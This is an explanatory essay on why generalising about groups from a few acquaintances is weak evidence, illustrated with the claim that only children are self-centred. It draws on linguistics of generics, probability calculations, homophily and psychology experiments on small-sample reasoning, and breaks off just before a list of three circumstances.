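# Generalising from People We Know: Anecdote, Narrative and Disconfirmation

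## What a generalisation from acquaintances claims

A personal generalisation is a claim about a whole group of people that rests on the few members the speaker knows or has heard about. People make such claims about nationalities, professions, generations and kinds of family. The habit comes from relying on the experience closest to hand. Ganuthula (2024), in *The limits of personal experience*, describes how people facing a decision consult their own experience first, then that of people close to them, and look further only when both run short. Philosophers and linguists study what such general sentences mean, statisticians work out what a few cases can show about a group, and psychologists and economists investigate why the conclusions convince people.

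Suppose someone knows three only children, finds all three self-centred, and concludes that only children are self-centred. The population is everyone the claim is about, here all only children, though the speaker has probably not considered whether this means those in one country, those alive today, or adults as well as children. The sample is the part of the population the speaker has observed, here three people. Prevalence is the share of a group that has a given trait. It is 100 per cent in the sample, but nobody in the conversation knows what it is in the population. The comparison group is people outside the group in question, here people with siblings. Without knowing how prevalent self-centredness is among them, the speaker cannot say that only children are different from anyone else.

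Some writers use "prevalence" for a person's expectation. In *The Language of Generalization*, the psychologists Tessler and Goodman (2016) use it for the probability a person gives to the next member of a category having the feature. This can differ greatly from the share of the category that has the feature. After meeting three self-centred only children, a speaker may be nearly certain that the fourth will be self-centred too, even if only 30 per cent of only children are.

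### Five readings of one sentence

The sentence "only children are self-centred" contains no number and no word such as "all" or "most". Linguists call a general sentence of this kind a generic. A speaker could mean at least five things by it:

- Every only child is self-centred. This is true only if the prevalence is 100 per cent.
- Most only children are self-centred. This is true if the prevalence is above 50 per cent.
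- Only children are self-centred more often than people with siblings. This is true if their prevalence is the higher of the two, however low both may be.
- Being an only child makes people self-centred. This is true if the same people would turn out self-centred clearly more often without siblings than with them.
- Only children are typically self-centred, in some sense the speaker leaves open. This is true if the prevalence passes a threshold that the context supplies, or if self-centredness is normal for an only child. Theorists disagree about which.

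The readings differ even in a simple case. The figures below describe an invented region of 6,000 people, where most only children live in the city.

| | City | Countryside | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-centred only children | 320 of 800 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 360 of 1,200 (30%) |
| Self-centred people with siblings | 640 of 1,600 (40%) | 320 of 3,200 (10%) | 960 of 4,800 (20%) |

A resident could easily know three of the 360 self-centred only children and none of the other 840, yet neither all nor most of the 1,200 are self-centred. Tessler and Goodman treat such words as thresholds on the prevalence *p*. "Some" requires *p* > 0 and "most" requires *p* > 0.5, so a prevalence of 30 per cent satisfies "some" but not "most".

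The comparison with people with siblings would be true if 30 per cent of only children and 20 per cent of people with siblings were self-centred. Kochari, Van Rooij and Schulz (2020), in *Generics and Alternatives*, take this reading from the linguist Ariel Cohen, who called it relative. Their example is "Dutchmen are good sailors", said of the seventeenth century. People accept it, although only a small percentage of Dutchmen were good sailors, because the percentage was higher than among Frenchmen or Spaniards. In symbols, the relative reading is P(*f* | *G*) > P(*f* | not *G*), meaning that the feature is more probable inside the group than outside it. If instead 70 per cent of only children and 80 per cent of people with siblings were self-centred, "most" would be true and the comparison false, but a speaker who had looked only at only children could not tell that the comparison was false.

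The causal reading is false in the region. City life goes with self-centredness, only children happen to live in the city, and within each place siblings make no difference at all. Kochari and colleagues express the point with a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which P(*f* | do(*G*)) is the probability of the feature if one could make people members of the group and leave everything else about them alone. To calculate it, one takes the prevalence among only children in each place and weights it by the share of all residents who live there. The city holds 2,400 of the 6,000 residents, or 40 per cent:

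P(self-centred | do(only child)) = 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.22

The same calculation for people with siblings also gives 0.22, so the causal effect is zero. The table shows 30 per cent because two thirds of the only children live in the city, which gives 0.40 × 2/3 + 0.10 × 1/3. If only children were spread across city and countryside in the same proportions as everyone else, the comparison would also have shown no difference.

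That leaves the sentence as people ordinarily say it, with nothing specified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives examples that show why the meaning of such sentences is hard to pin down. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred does, and reject "books are paperbacks", although more than 80 per cent of books are. No fixed percentage can account for both judgements. Tessler and Goodman keep a threshold but let it vary with context, as the threshold for "tall" differs between people and buildings. What a listener knows about the trait in other categories helps to set it. Other theorists read a generic as a statement about normal members, so an albino raven is no objection to "ravens are black". One proposal ties the meaning to the stereotype people hold, but many people may think of snakes as slimy,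 and snakes are still not slimy. Likewise, a widespread stereotype of the selfish only child cannot make "only children are selfish" true.

Even the comparative reading, the least problematic of the looser ones, does not always match what people mean. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample from the philosopher Bernhard Nickel, in which the Dutch have a larger share of superb sailors than their neighbours but most Dutch sailors are dreadful. The comparison is true, yet "Dutchmen are good sailors" sounds false. So a survey finding that only children are somewhat more often self-centred would establish that comparison, but it would not oblige anyone to accept the bare sentence "only children are self-centred".

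### Whether a case counts, how much, and what would refute the claim

Arguments about personal generalisations often stall because people are asking different questions, which can have different answers: whether three acquaintances are any evidence at all, how strong that evidence is, and whether anything could change the speaker's mind.

A case is evidence for a claim if the speaker is more likely to come across it when the claim is true than when it is false. In *Fooling Yourself*, the economists Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this definition. Participants read about a series of thefts with two suspects and received clues one at a time, knowing how likely each type of clue was if each suspect was guilty. Some clues named a suspect and so favoured one answer. Others described details of the investigation and were equally likely whoever the thief was, so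 they gave no reason to revise a belief.

If the speaker met the three only children by chance, their self-centredness is some evidence that the trait is common among only children. If a friend passes on only her stories about spoilt only children, all three will be spoilt whether the prevalence is 30 per cent or 80, so the count tells us very little about how common the trait is. Three self-centred only children met by chance slightly support the claim that most only children are self-centred. They give much less support to the claim that only children are more self-centred than people with siblings, since the speaker would probably meet three like them in a region where nearly everybody is self-centred.

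People usually quote the saying "the plural of anecdote is data" with a "not" before "data", to dismiss individual cases. Fred Shapiro (2004), in *Plural of anecdote is data*, published an e-mail from the political scientist Raymond Wolfinger, who recalled using the original version in a graduate seminar at Stanford in 1969–70, in reply to a student who had dismissed a factual statement as a mere anecdote. Richard Winters, in a tribute to Wolfinger on the political science site Good Authority, remembers being that student. Shapiro, who edited the *Yale Dictionary of Quotations*, remarked that the saying had since turned into its opposite in some people's minds.

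Both versions are partly right. Perfors, in *The singular of data is anecdote*, points out that every data point in a scientific study is an anecdote, if usually a dull one. That is true of what a data point contains, but it leaves out how the case was selected. In the narrower sense, an anecdote is a report of a single case that someone found worth telling, whereas a researcher who draws names from a list records the dull cases along with the striking ones. A hundred anecdotes can therefore be evidence of what people like to tell.

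The strength of evidence from acquaintances depends on which possibilities it has to separate. Three self-centred only children, met by chance, are strong evidence against a prevalence of one in a hundred but barely help to distinguish 80 per cent from 90. The strength of the evidence also depends on the trait. Tessler and Goodman give the example of an unfamiliar animal, the "wug". Someone who sees several two-legged wugs may reasonably infer that all wugs have two legs, but a wug with a broken wing is little evidence about the wings of the rest. The speaker has to know already, or guess, whether self-centredness is more like having two legs or more like having a broken wing.

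A person can have decent evidence for a belief that nothing would make them give up, so whether the belief could be shown wrong is a separate question. In another story about Wolfinger's seminar, Winters recalls proposing to study how mismatches between a person's income, education and occupation affect political participation, following a hypothesis of the sociologist Gerhard Lenski. Wolfinger sent him to the blackboard to draw the tables that would show that he and Lenski were wrong. Winters was dumbfounded and thought the request was backwards.

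The claim about only children can be laid out in a table with two rows, only children and people with siblings, and two columns, self-centred and not. The comparison would be refuted if the same percentage of both groups were self-centred. "Most" would be refuted if only a minority of only children were self-centred, and "all" if a single only child were not. The speaker's three acquaintances are all self-centred only children, so they fall in one cell and cannot test the claim, whatever else they contribute to it. The causal reading needs a separate table for each background condition that matters, as with the city and the countryside.

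Nobody can draw the table that would refute a bare generic until the speaker says more. Schiller, in *Genericity and Inductive Inference*, regards this tolerance of exceptions as part of what makes generics useful. He starts from sensible action and infers the belief behind it. A person whom several dogs have treated viciously may have good reason to avoid the dog park on the way home, without needing to believe that all dogs are vicious. In his view, such experience supports a generic belief, which disposes the person to expect the trait in the next dog and survives meeting a gentle one. Schiller adds that the instinct is typically but not always correct. This is a persuasive account of everyday caution, but it has a drawback when the kind is a group of people. The speaker now expects the trait in every only child they meet, and there is no agreed number of generous ones that would count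 against that expectation.

### Stories and narratives

Speakers usually do more than count their three cases. They recount what one of the three did at a birthday party and explain why an only child would do it. In *Learning From False Stories*, the economists Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) distinguish stories from narratives. A story is a concrete account of a specific event, which people use as data, while a narrative organises how people interpret data. The account of the birthday party is a story. "They never had to share, so they expect to come first" is a narrative because it gives a cause, and a listener can apply it to only children the speaker has never met.

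Usage is looser outside that paper. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, report that economics has no commonly accepted definition of a narrative and propose "a causal explanation that makes sense of a collection of events". They also distinguish narratives about one particular event from narratives about a repeating pattern, and the narrative about sharing is of the second kind. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, likewise define a narrative as a causal account of why an event occurred, which people then use to interpret data and make forecasts. But in the published article of the same title, they describe narratives as the stories people tell to explain economic events, which blurs the distinction between "story" and "narrative".

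The distinction matters because a listener has to check the anecdote and the narrative differently. For the anecdote, the listener can ask whether the birthday party happened as described and whether the speaker picked it out from many uneventful ones. Checking the narrative requires evidence about causes, the fourth claim on the list above. The narrative also affects how the speaker interprets the next case. Someone who believes the account about sharing can meet a generous only child, conclude that the parents must have worked hard to prevent the usual result, and so treat an apparent exception as confirmation.

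Statistics, the usual alternative to stories, are numbers that summarise many cases. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, defining stories as qualitative content about individual instances and statistics as quantitative data about collections of observations. Musolff and colleagues use "statistic" more loosely, for a single analyst's verdict on a company, and acknowledge that this departs from convention. This difference affects how far their results apply to averages and percentages.

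Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the speaker's claim. We can use probability theory to calculate how far three cases should move a belief, given assumptions about how the speaker came to meet them. Laboratory experimenters can measure how far people generalise from a few cases and whether a story sways them more than a number, though mostly in artificial tasks. Logic determines which observations contradict which readings of the claim, and psychologists can study why believers set such observations aside. Researchers can test how accurate people's impressions of their friends and relatives are by surveying them and checking the answers against known figures. Researchers who collect online posts can count what people assert and how others reply, but they learn little about people who never post. To estimate the two prevalences, researchers need samples that represent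 both only children and people with siblings. To support the causal claim, they must also account for every background difference that confounds the comparison, as the city does in the invented region.

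## What probability theory allows a few cases to show

Suppose first that the speaker met the three only children at random, as if drawing names from a list of every only child alive. Nobody meets people that way, but this is the case in which acquaintances are most informative, and it lets us calculate how much one, three or five of them should change a belief.

### What one case is worth

In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) work out what a person can learn from a single draw from an urn of 100 chips, each either blue or red, in unknown proportions. They begin with a uniform prior. A prior is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possibilities before seeing any evidence, and a uniform prior makes them all equal. There are 101 possibilities, from no blue chips to 100, so each starts at about 0.0099, and the chance that the first chip is blue is one half.

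Now someone draws a blue chip. The urn with no blue chips drops out. Every other possibility gains or loses according to how probable it made a blue draw. The urn with 80 blue chips rises to 0.0099 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.0158, while the urn with 20 falls to about 0.004. Averaging over all the possibilities with their new probabilities gives a chance of 0.67 that the next chip is blue. For a large population the whole calculation shrinks to a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession, in which *k* is the number of cases with the trait among *n* observed:

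expected prevalence = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Someone who starts with no idea how common self-centredness is among only children, then meets a self-centred one by chance, should estimate its prevalence at 2/3. A second such case raises the estimate to 3/4, and a third to 4/5. The first case adds 17 percentage points to the initial estimate of 1/2, the second adds 8 and the third 5. "That's only one example" is a fair complaint about how much remains uncertain, but the first example shifts the estimate more than any later one of the same kind.

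The psychologist Robyn Dawes used this arithmetic in 1989 to defend people who generalise from themselves, and restated the argument in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999). People who would do something think it more common than do people who would not, and psychologists had treated this as a bias, the "false consensus effect". Dawes replied that a person's own answer is as good a draw from the population as a stranger's. If one person draws a blue chip from a bag and another draws a red one, they ought to give different estimates of the bag's contents. If their estimates ought to be the same, they learned nothing from the first draw, and would learn nothing from a second, and so on up to a sample of 100,000.

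In Dawes's worked example, three people answer two yes/no questions. One says yes to the first question and two say yes to the second. Each person estimates what proportion of the group said yes to each question, knowing only their own answers. Always estimating one half gives a mean squared error of 1/36. Estimating 5/9 after answering yes and 4/9 after answering no reduces it to 2/81, about a tenth less. Dawes recalls that colleagues accepted this result but put it down to the group's size, since each person made up a third of it. He answered that the correlation between single answers and overall percentages does not depend on group size.

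A shorter argument also shows why he was right. In any uneven two-way split, most people belong to the majority. If 70 per cent of people share a taste, then 70 per cent of those who assume that their own taste is the common one are correct. Krueger and Clement accept this but object that people give their own answers too much weight. In one of their experiments, a student's own answer counted for more than twice as much in the student's estimates as a randomly chosen stranger's, although the two are equally informative. Dawes grants that this would be a real error.

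The defence also requires that people belong to the population they are judging. Dawes mentions a study in which business students would have done badly at predicting consumer preferences from their own tastes, which ran opposite to the consumers'. Likewise, speakers with siblings learn nothing direct about only children by examining their own character.

### Claims that one case can settle

One case can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. A generous only child disproves "all only children are self-centred", and a self-centred one disproves "no only children are self-centred". Neither refutation needs a prior or a random sample, and it doesn't matter how the speaker came across the case. But the speaker has to be right about the case, and it is easier to be right about a raven's colour than about a person's character.

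Meeting three self-centred only children is strong evidence against a prevalence of 1 per cent but hardly helps to distinguish 80 per cent from 90. If one only child in a hundred were self-centred, the chance of meeting three self-centred ones in a row would be one in a million. At a prevalence of 80 per cent the chance is 51 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 73. Three cases therefore favour 80 per cent over 1 per cent by about half a million to one, but 90 over 80 by only 1.4 to one.

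Sometimes one case is also enough to establish a general claim. In her doctoral thesis of 1903, Marie Curie described the shape of radium chloride crystals and reported that barium chloride forms exactly the same ones. She had prepared only a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride, but other scientists accepted her description as true of radium chloride everywhere. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, asks what entitled them to. A century of research on minerals had shown that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. Without that knowledge, the inference "some are, so all are" would not have been enough, because Curie's samples were also all in Paris and nobody concluded that radium chloride is found only there. Some substances have two or more crystal forms, so Curie was still taking a risk.

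Thagard and Nisbett (1982), in *Variability and confirmation*, tied the force of an instance to how much the members of the kind vary. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, list low variability as a condition for confident generalisation, along with more instances and an unbiased sample. Laplace's rule can account for variability if we represent what the speaker already believes as imaginary earlier cases, *a* with the trait and *b* without it. After *k* of *n* observed cases show the trait, its expected prevalence is (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*). The uniform prior sets both *a* and *b* to 1. When *a* and *b* are equal, a large total means the speaker is sure that the kind divides about evenly, and a total below 1 means the speaker expects nearly all members to be alike but does not know which way.

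| What the speaker believes about the kind | Imaginary cases (with, without) | Expected prevalence at the start | After one case | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members are nearly all alike, one way or the other | 0.1, 0.1 | 50% | 92% | 97% |
| Any prevalence is as likely as any other | 1, 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Members divide about evenly | 10, 10 | 50% | 52% | 57% |

All three speakers begin by expecting 50 per cent and see the same cases. Crystal shapes belong in the top row, but self-centredness does not, because everyone has met people who are self-centred and people who are not, even in the same family.

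### What the speaker already knew

The uniform prior in the middle row is less neutral than it looks, because its results depend on how many classes people are divided into. Krueger and Clement use it because they regard it as the most cautious choice for someone who knows nothing. But suppose there are three classes instead of two, say self-centred, average and generous, and every mixture of the three is equally likely. The expected share of self-centred people then starts at one third, and one self-centred case raises it to one half instead of two thirds.

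Norton has a more basic objection. He argues that someone whose evidence supports neither a claim nor its opposite should be able to give both a low value. Probability theory forbids this, because the two probabilities must add up to one. He concludes that probabilities cannot satisfactorily represent having no evidence either way. His position is contested. The uniform prior works well when somebody has filled the urn by a method that makes all mixtures equally likely, but the population of only children was not produced by such a method.

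Most speakers have met hundreds of people and have some idea how common self-centredness is. Suppose a speaker's idea is equivalent to ten imaginary cases, two self-centred and eight not. The speaker starts by expecting 20 per cent of only children to be self-centred, and meeting three who are raises this to 5/13, or 38 per cent. The choice of prior makes a larger difference to the claim that most only children are self-centred. Under the uniform prior, three cases raise the probability of that claim from 50 per cent to 94. For the speaker with ten imaginary cases, they raise it from 2 per cent to 19, which is a large change but still leaves the claim probably false.

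### How little five cases rule out

Statisticians often avoid priors by asking which prevalences are compatible with the observations. A common convention, the 95 per cent level, rules out any prevalence at which a result at least as extreme as the one observed would happen less than 5 times in 100. If someone knows five only children and all five are self-centred, the chance of that result at prevalence *p* is *p*⁵, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.55. So "every single one I know" is compatible with a population in which 45 per cent of only children are not self-centred.

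| Cases in a row with the trait | Expected prevalence, from a uniform prior | Lowest prevalence compatible at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 5% |
| 3 | 80% | 37% |
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 14 | 94% | 81% |
| 29 | 97% | 90% |

If three acquaintances all share a trait, its prevalence could still be 37 per cent, which would make it false to say that most people have it. Excluding every prevalence below 90 per cent takes 29 acquaintances, all with the trait.

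Five out of five is also the tidiest result the speaker could have had. If one of the five turns out to be generous, the prevalence could be well above 80 per cent or well below it, and the usual practice is to allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error on each side. Four out of five is then compatible with anything from about 28 per cent to above 99. The sample has excluded very little except "hardly any" and "all". (On this stricter practice the lower limit for five out of five also drops, from 55 per cent to 48, so even a clean sweep of five does not quite establish a majority.)

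People have some feeling for this. Nisbett and colleagues imagine a grandparent who is baffled that all nine grandchildren are boys. Most listeners would find the bafflement reasonable, but it would sound odd with only three grandchildren, because three boys in a row can easily happen by luck. If boys and girls are equally likely, the probability of nine boys is 1 in 512 and the probability of three is 1 in 8. If half of all only children are self-centred, three self-centred only children out of three are just as unremarkable as three grandsons, but people seldom see them that way.

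### Acquaintances who resemble the speaker

Knowing more people makes up for a small sample less than one would hope, because people tend to know others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. According to Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, in *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment*, homophily is strongest for race and ethnicity, age, religion and socioeconomic status. Their paper is mainly about how people search their memories when they estimate percentages, but it includes an example that makes homophily easy to measure.

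In their example, everyone votes either red or blue, and 60 per cent of the population vote red. A red voter's social circle, the family, friends and acquaintances they meet regularly, is 72 per cent red. That is 12 percentage points above the population share, out of a possible 40 if the whole circle voted red. The ratio, 12/40 = 0.3, is the Coleman index, named after the sociologist James Coleman. It is 0 when circles look like the population and 1 when people know only members of their own group.

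One way to picture an index *h* of 0.3 is that each acquaintance copies the speaker's vote with probability 0.3 and is otherwise a random member of the population. A red voter's circle then contains 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72 per cent red voters, as in the example, and a blue voter's contains 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent. Going by the people they know, both would conclude that their own party has a comfortable majority. The red voter would be right about the majority but overestimate its size, and the blue voter would be wrong.

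With this copying model, we can also calculate how much a large circle of acquaintances helps a speaker estimate how common a trait is. The calculation is this reference's own. Let *p* be the trait's prevalence in the population. Suppose each person scores 1 if they have the trait and 0 if they do not, and the speaker estimates *p* as the average score of *m* acquaintances.

1. Each acquaintance's score is 1 with probability *p*, whichever way it came about, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*).
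2. Two acquaintances have related scores only if both copied the speaker. This happens with probability *h* × *h*, so the covariance between them is *h*²*p*(1 − *p*).
3. The variance of the average is the sum of the *m* variances and the *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, divided by *m*². This comes to *p*(1 − *p*)[1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*)*h*²].
4. For *n* people picked at random, the variance of the average is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The circle is therefore worth as much as a random sample of 1 / [1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*)*h*²] people. This is its effective sample size.

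As *m* grows, the 1/*m* terms shrink towards zero and *h*² stays the same, so the effective sample size can approach 1/*h*² but never exceed it. For *h* = 0.3, the ceiling is 1/0.09, or about 11 people.

| Number of acquaintances | Effective size, *h* = 0.1 | Effective size, *h* = 0.3 | Effective size, *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
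| 150 | 60.2 | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 100 | 11.1 | 4 |

Homophily hardly matters with five acquaintances, because the sample is too small to tell us much anyway. It matters when someone says "I know hundreds of people and they all think this". At *h* = 0.3, going from 50 acquaintances to 150 is equivalent to adding one random stranger to the sample.

The model assumes that the speaker is a random member of the population, that *h* is the same for every acquaintance, that the speaker judges everyone's trait correctly, and that acquaintances resemble one another only through the speaker. The last is generous, since friends of the same person often know each other and live in the same place, and any further resemblance between them lowers the ceiling. In the invented region of the only-children example, a city resident whose acquaintances all live in the city would find that 40 per cent of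 the only children among them are self-centred. Meeting a thousand more would confirm that, although the regional figure is 30 per cent.

The ceiling applies to speakers who take the plain average of their circle, but a speaker who knew *h* could correct for it. The red voter would subtract 0.3 from 0.72 and divide by 0.7, the blue voter would just divide 0.42 by 0.7, and both would get 60 per cent. Hardly anyone knows *h* for the trait in question, though, and a guess that is somewhat off leaves an error that more friends will not remove. For a trait like self-centredness, *h* may also be much lower than 0.3, because people do not choose friends by it as they might by religion or income. At *h* = 0.1 the ceiling is 100, so a large circle is of some use.

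Low ceilings of this kind also occur outside the copying model. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied estimates from sources whose errors are related, such as forecasters who rely on similar data. They found that a set of such sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on the set's precision "tend to be remarkably low".

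### Cases that get noticed

So far the speaker has noticed every acquaintance equally. In practice, a guest who talks only about himself all evening is more memorable than one who behaves normally.

Suppose 1 person in 20 has some striking trait, and a speaker is ten times as likely to notice someone with it as someone without it. Out of 2,000 people the speaker comes across, 100 have the trait and 1,900 do not. If the speaker notices half of the 100 and one in twenty of the 1,900, that makes 50 people with the trait and 95 without. About 34 per cent of the people noticed (50 of 145) have the trait, compared with 5 per cent of everyone the speaker came across.

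The quick way to do this calculation is with odds. A prevalence of 1 in 20 is odds of 1 to 19. Noticing multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 19, which is 34 per cent again. It follows that any trait held by more than 1 person in 11 would make up the majority of the cases this speaker notices. Meeting twice as many people would not help, since it would double both the 50 and the 95. The speaker would feel surer of the 34 per cent and be just as wrong. (The factor of ten is an illustration. What it really is for a given trait and a given observer is usually unknown, and so the speaker cannot simply divide it out.)

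Selection can also affect who speaks. Suppose 1,000 residents of the invented region, where 30 per cent of only children are self-centred, each meet three only children by chance. About 27 of them will meet three self-centred ones, because 0.3³ = 0.027, and about 343 will meet no self-centred ones. The 27 report their experience accurately, and each has the three cases that this section began with. If only they bring the subject up, their listeners will hear of about 81 only children, all self-centred.

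Noticing can also affect who we count as an only child. People often don't know whether a colleague has siblings. If a colleague behaves selfishly and a friend remarks "he must be an only child", one of them may find out, and they add the case to their examples if the guess was right. In the invented region, 360 of the 1,320 self-centred people are only children, so the guess would be right 27 per cent of the time. The other 73 per cent of cases would probably not be mentioned again.

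### The people with siblings

Every calculation up to this point has left out the comparison group, the people the speaker knows who have siblings.

Dawes describes the same gap in the investigation of air crashes. In October 1979 a Western Airlines plane landed at night in Mexico City on a runway closed for construction and hit a truck. It is easy to list causes from the cockpit recording: the crew had slept little, smog hid the runway, the radio failed two minutes before the landing, and the control tower was vague and then, under stress, confused the two runways. Dawes finds the list plausible but nearly useless for predicting crashes. Crews are often tired, the weather is often bad, and radios sometimes fail. To learn whether these factors distinguish crashes from ordinary flights, investigators would have to compare the recording with those of successful landings, but airlines erased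 those without analysing them.

Suppose the speaker now goes through everyone they know well. Of these 13 people, three are only children, and the speaker judges all three self-centred, along with six of the ten who have siblings. The rates are 100 per cent and 60 per cent. But nine of the 13 are self-centred altogether, and if three "only child" labels were handed out at random, all three would land on self-centred people in 84 of the 286 possible ways, or 29 per cent of the time. A gap of 40 percentage points is therefore ordinary in a group this small, even when being an only child makes no difference. The high overall rate of self-centredness reflects the speaker's friends, or standards, more than it reflects only children.

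Looking at the other group also helps because some distortions affect both groups and partly cancel. Suppose the speaker notices self-centredness ten times as readily as its absence, in everybody. In the whole region, where the true figures are 30 per cent for only children and 20 per cent for people with siblings, the noticed shares would be 81 and 71 per cent. Both are far too high, but they are in the right order. In the countryside, where the true figure is 10 per cent for both groups, the noticed share would be 53 per cent for both, and the speaker would rightly see no difference.

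The factor no longer cancels if the speaker watches only children more closely than people with siblings. If it is ten for only children and two for people with siblings, the noticed shares in the countryside become 53 and 18 per cent, and a difference appears where there is none. Somebody who already believes that only children are selfish is likely to watch them more closely.

Some engineer friends of Dawes disagreed with his point about air crashes. They had worked on artificial heart valves, and in the early days some patients had developed blood clots and died. The engineers had looked back over those cases, suspected the shape of the valve, and turned out to be right. But they had then run experiments to see whether a new shape did what they expected, which they had not thought worth mentioning. A speaker with a theory about only children could run a similar test on a small scale by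 writing down how self-centred each of the next twenty people they meet seems, and asking about siblings only afterwards. In the invented region, about four of the twenty would be only children, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

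## Experiments on generalising from few cases

Three cases give only a very uncertain estimate of how common a trait is, but people who generalise from their acquaintances seldom sound uncertain. Psychologists have studied how people treat small samples since the early 1970s, and their first subjects were other psychologists.

### Trust in small samples

In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two small groups of professionals at meetings of psychologists to imagine a researcher who tests 20 people and gets a result that is only just statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. The researcher then tests ten more people. Asked how likely it was that the result for these ten alone would also be significant, the professionals gave a median answer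 of 85 per cent.

The right answer is a little under 50 percent. The result from the first 20 people was 2.23 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves an average. If the true effect equals the one found in those 20 people, a group of ten will on average give a result 2.23 × √(10/20) = 1.58 standard errors from zero. The test for the smaller group requires 1.64, so slightly more than half of such groups will fail it.

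The law of large numbers is a theorem that the average of a random sample tends to get closer to the population average as the sample grows. Tversky and Kahneman joked that their colleagues also believed in a law of small numbers. Someone with that belief will treat three only children they know as representative of all only children.

Two small groups answering one question are not much evidence by themselves. Hong and Feldman registered a plan to repeat the study, and Syed (2023) recommended the plan for acceptance in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers"?* Other researchers have since found the same belief with different tasks. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid participants for accuracy and found that they overestimated how often a short run of coin flips would divide evenly between heads and tails. They also underestimated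 how close a large sample would come to an even split.

In *Subjective Probability*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) tested people without training in statistics. They described a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Each hospital spent a year recording the days on which more than 60 per cent of the babies were boys, and participants had to say which recorded more such days. The proportion of boys varies more from day to day in the small hospital, so it should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25. This version went to 50 Stanford undergraduates, who could earn an extra dollar for a correct answer. Of these, 10 chose the small hospital, 12 chose the large one and 28 said the numbers would be about the same.

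Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge how probable a sample is by how closely it resembles its population, a habit they called representativeness. A day with 60 per cent boys resembles a population with 50 per cent equally well in either hospital, and because sample size doesn't affect the resemblance, people ignore it. In Israel, they asked different groups to estimate how often 10, 100 or 1,000 daily births would contain various percentages of boys, and the median estimates were indistinguishable. In reality, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 17 days in 100 when there are 10 births a day, on about 2 days in 100 when there are 100, and practically never when there are 1,000.

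People make a related mistake when they infer the source of a sample. Kahneman and Tversky described two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked X and the other with one third. Someone picks a deck at random and draws some cards from it. The problem is to judge how probable it is that the cards came from the deck with mostly Xs.

| Cards drawn | Correct probability | Median answer |
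|---|---|---|
| 4 marked X, 2 not | 80% | 68% |
| 8 marked X, 4 not | 94% | 70% |
| 40 marked X, 20 not | 99.9999% | 70% |

The respondents apparently looked at the proportion of Xs, which is two thirds every time, and gave an answer close to it. In this problem the odds depend on the difference between the two counts, since each surplus X doubles them. Five Xs and one other card therefore give odds of 2⁴, or 16 to 1, while 40 and 20 give 2²⁰, or about a million to 1. Yet respondents found the five and one much more convincing. A speaker who trusts "five of the six I know" over a survey that finds 40 out of 60 is making the same mistake, apart from any question about how the speaker came to know those six.

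Training did not cure it. Kahneman and Tversky asked 115 Michigan students, all of whom had taken a statistics course, whether a random sample came from American men (average height 5 ft 10 in) or American women (5 ft 4 in). In one version the sample was a single person of 5 ft 10. In the other it was six people who averaged 5 ft 8. The median student gave odds of 8 to 1 that the single person was a man and only 2.5 to 1 that the six people were men, and 86 of the 115 thought the single person was the stronger evidence. The six are far stronger. (Kahneman and Tversky print the correct odds as 16 and 29 to 1. With the standard deviation of 2.5 inches in their question, they come to about 18 and 317.)

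### How large the neglect is

The economist Daniel Benjamin reports in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (2019) that researchers have replicated the hospital problem in several dozen studies, with many variants. The variants show that people have some sense that larger samples are more accurate, but many do not see that small samples will therefore produce extreme results more often. In an experiment by Well and colleagues, only 8 per cent of students correctly said that a centre measuring 25 men a day would record an average height above six feet more often than a centre measuring 100. But 59 per cent correctly chose the larger centre when asked which one's average would be closer to the national average on a given day.

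Benjamin also measured this neglect by pooling 147 problems like the one with the decks, from 14 papers. At a fixed proportion of Xs, the logarithm of the odds should grow in proportion to the sample size, so sample size should have a weight of 1 in people's answers. He estimated a weight of 0.41, or 0.56 in experiments that paid for accuracy. If a person correctly gives odds of 4 to 1 after four Xs and two others, they should give 256 to 1 after a sample four times as large with the same proportion of Xs. With a weight of 0.41, they would give about 12 to 1.

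Even so, people in Benjamin's pooled data mostly infer too little from a few cases rather than too much. Someone who draws a single X in the problem with the decks should be 67 per cent sure of having the deck with mostly Xs, but the average response to single draws corresponds to about 62 per cent. Benjamin was surprised by how consistent this result was across experiments, since most of us can remember seeing somebody jump to a conclusion.

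He lists three circumstances in which people do go too far, and all of them can arise when somebody judges a group from acquaintances:

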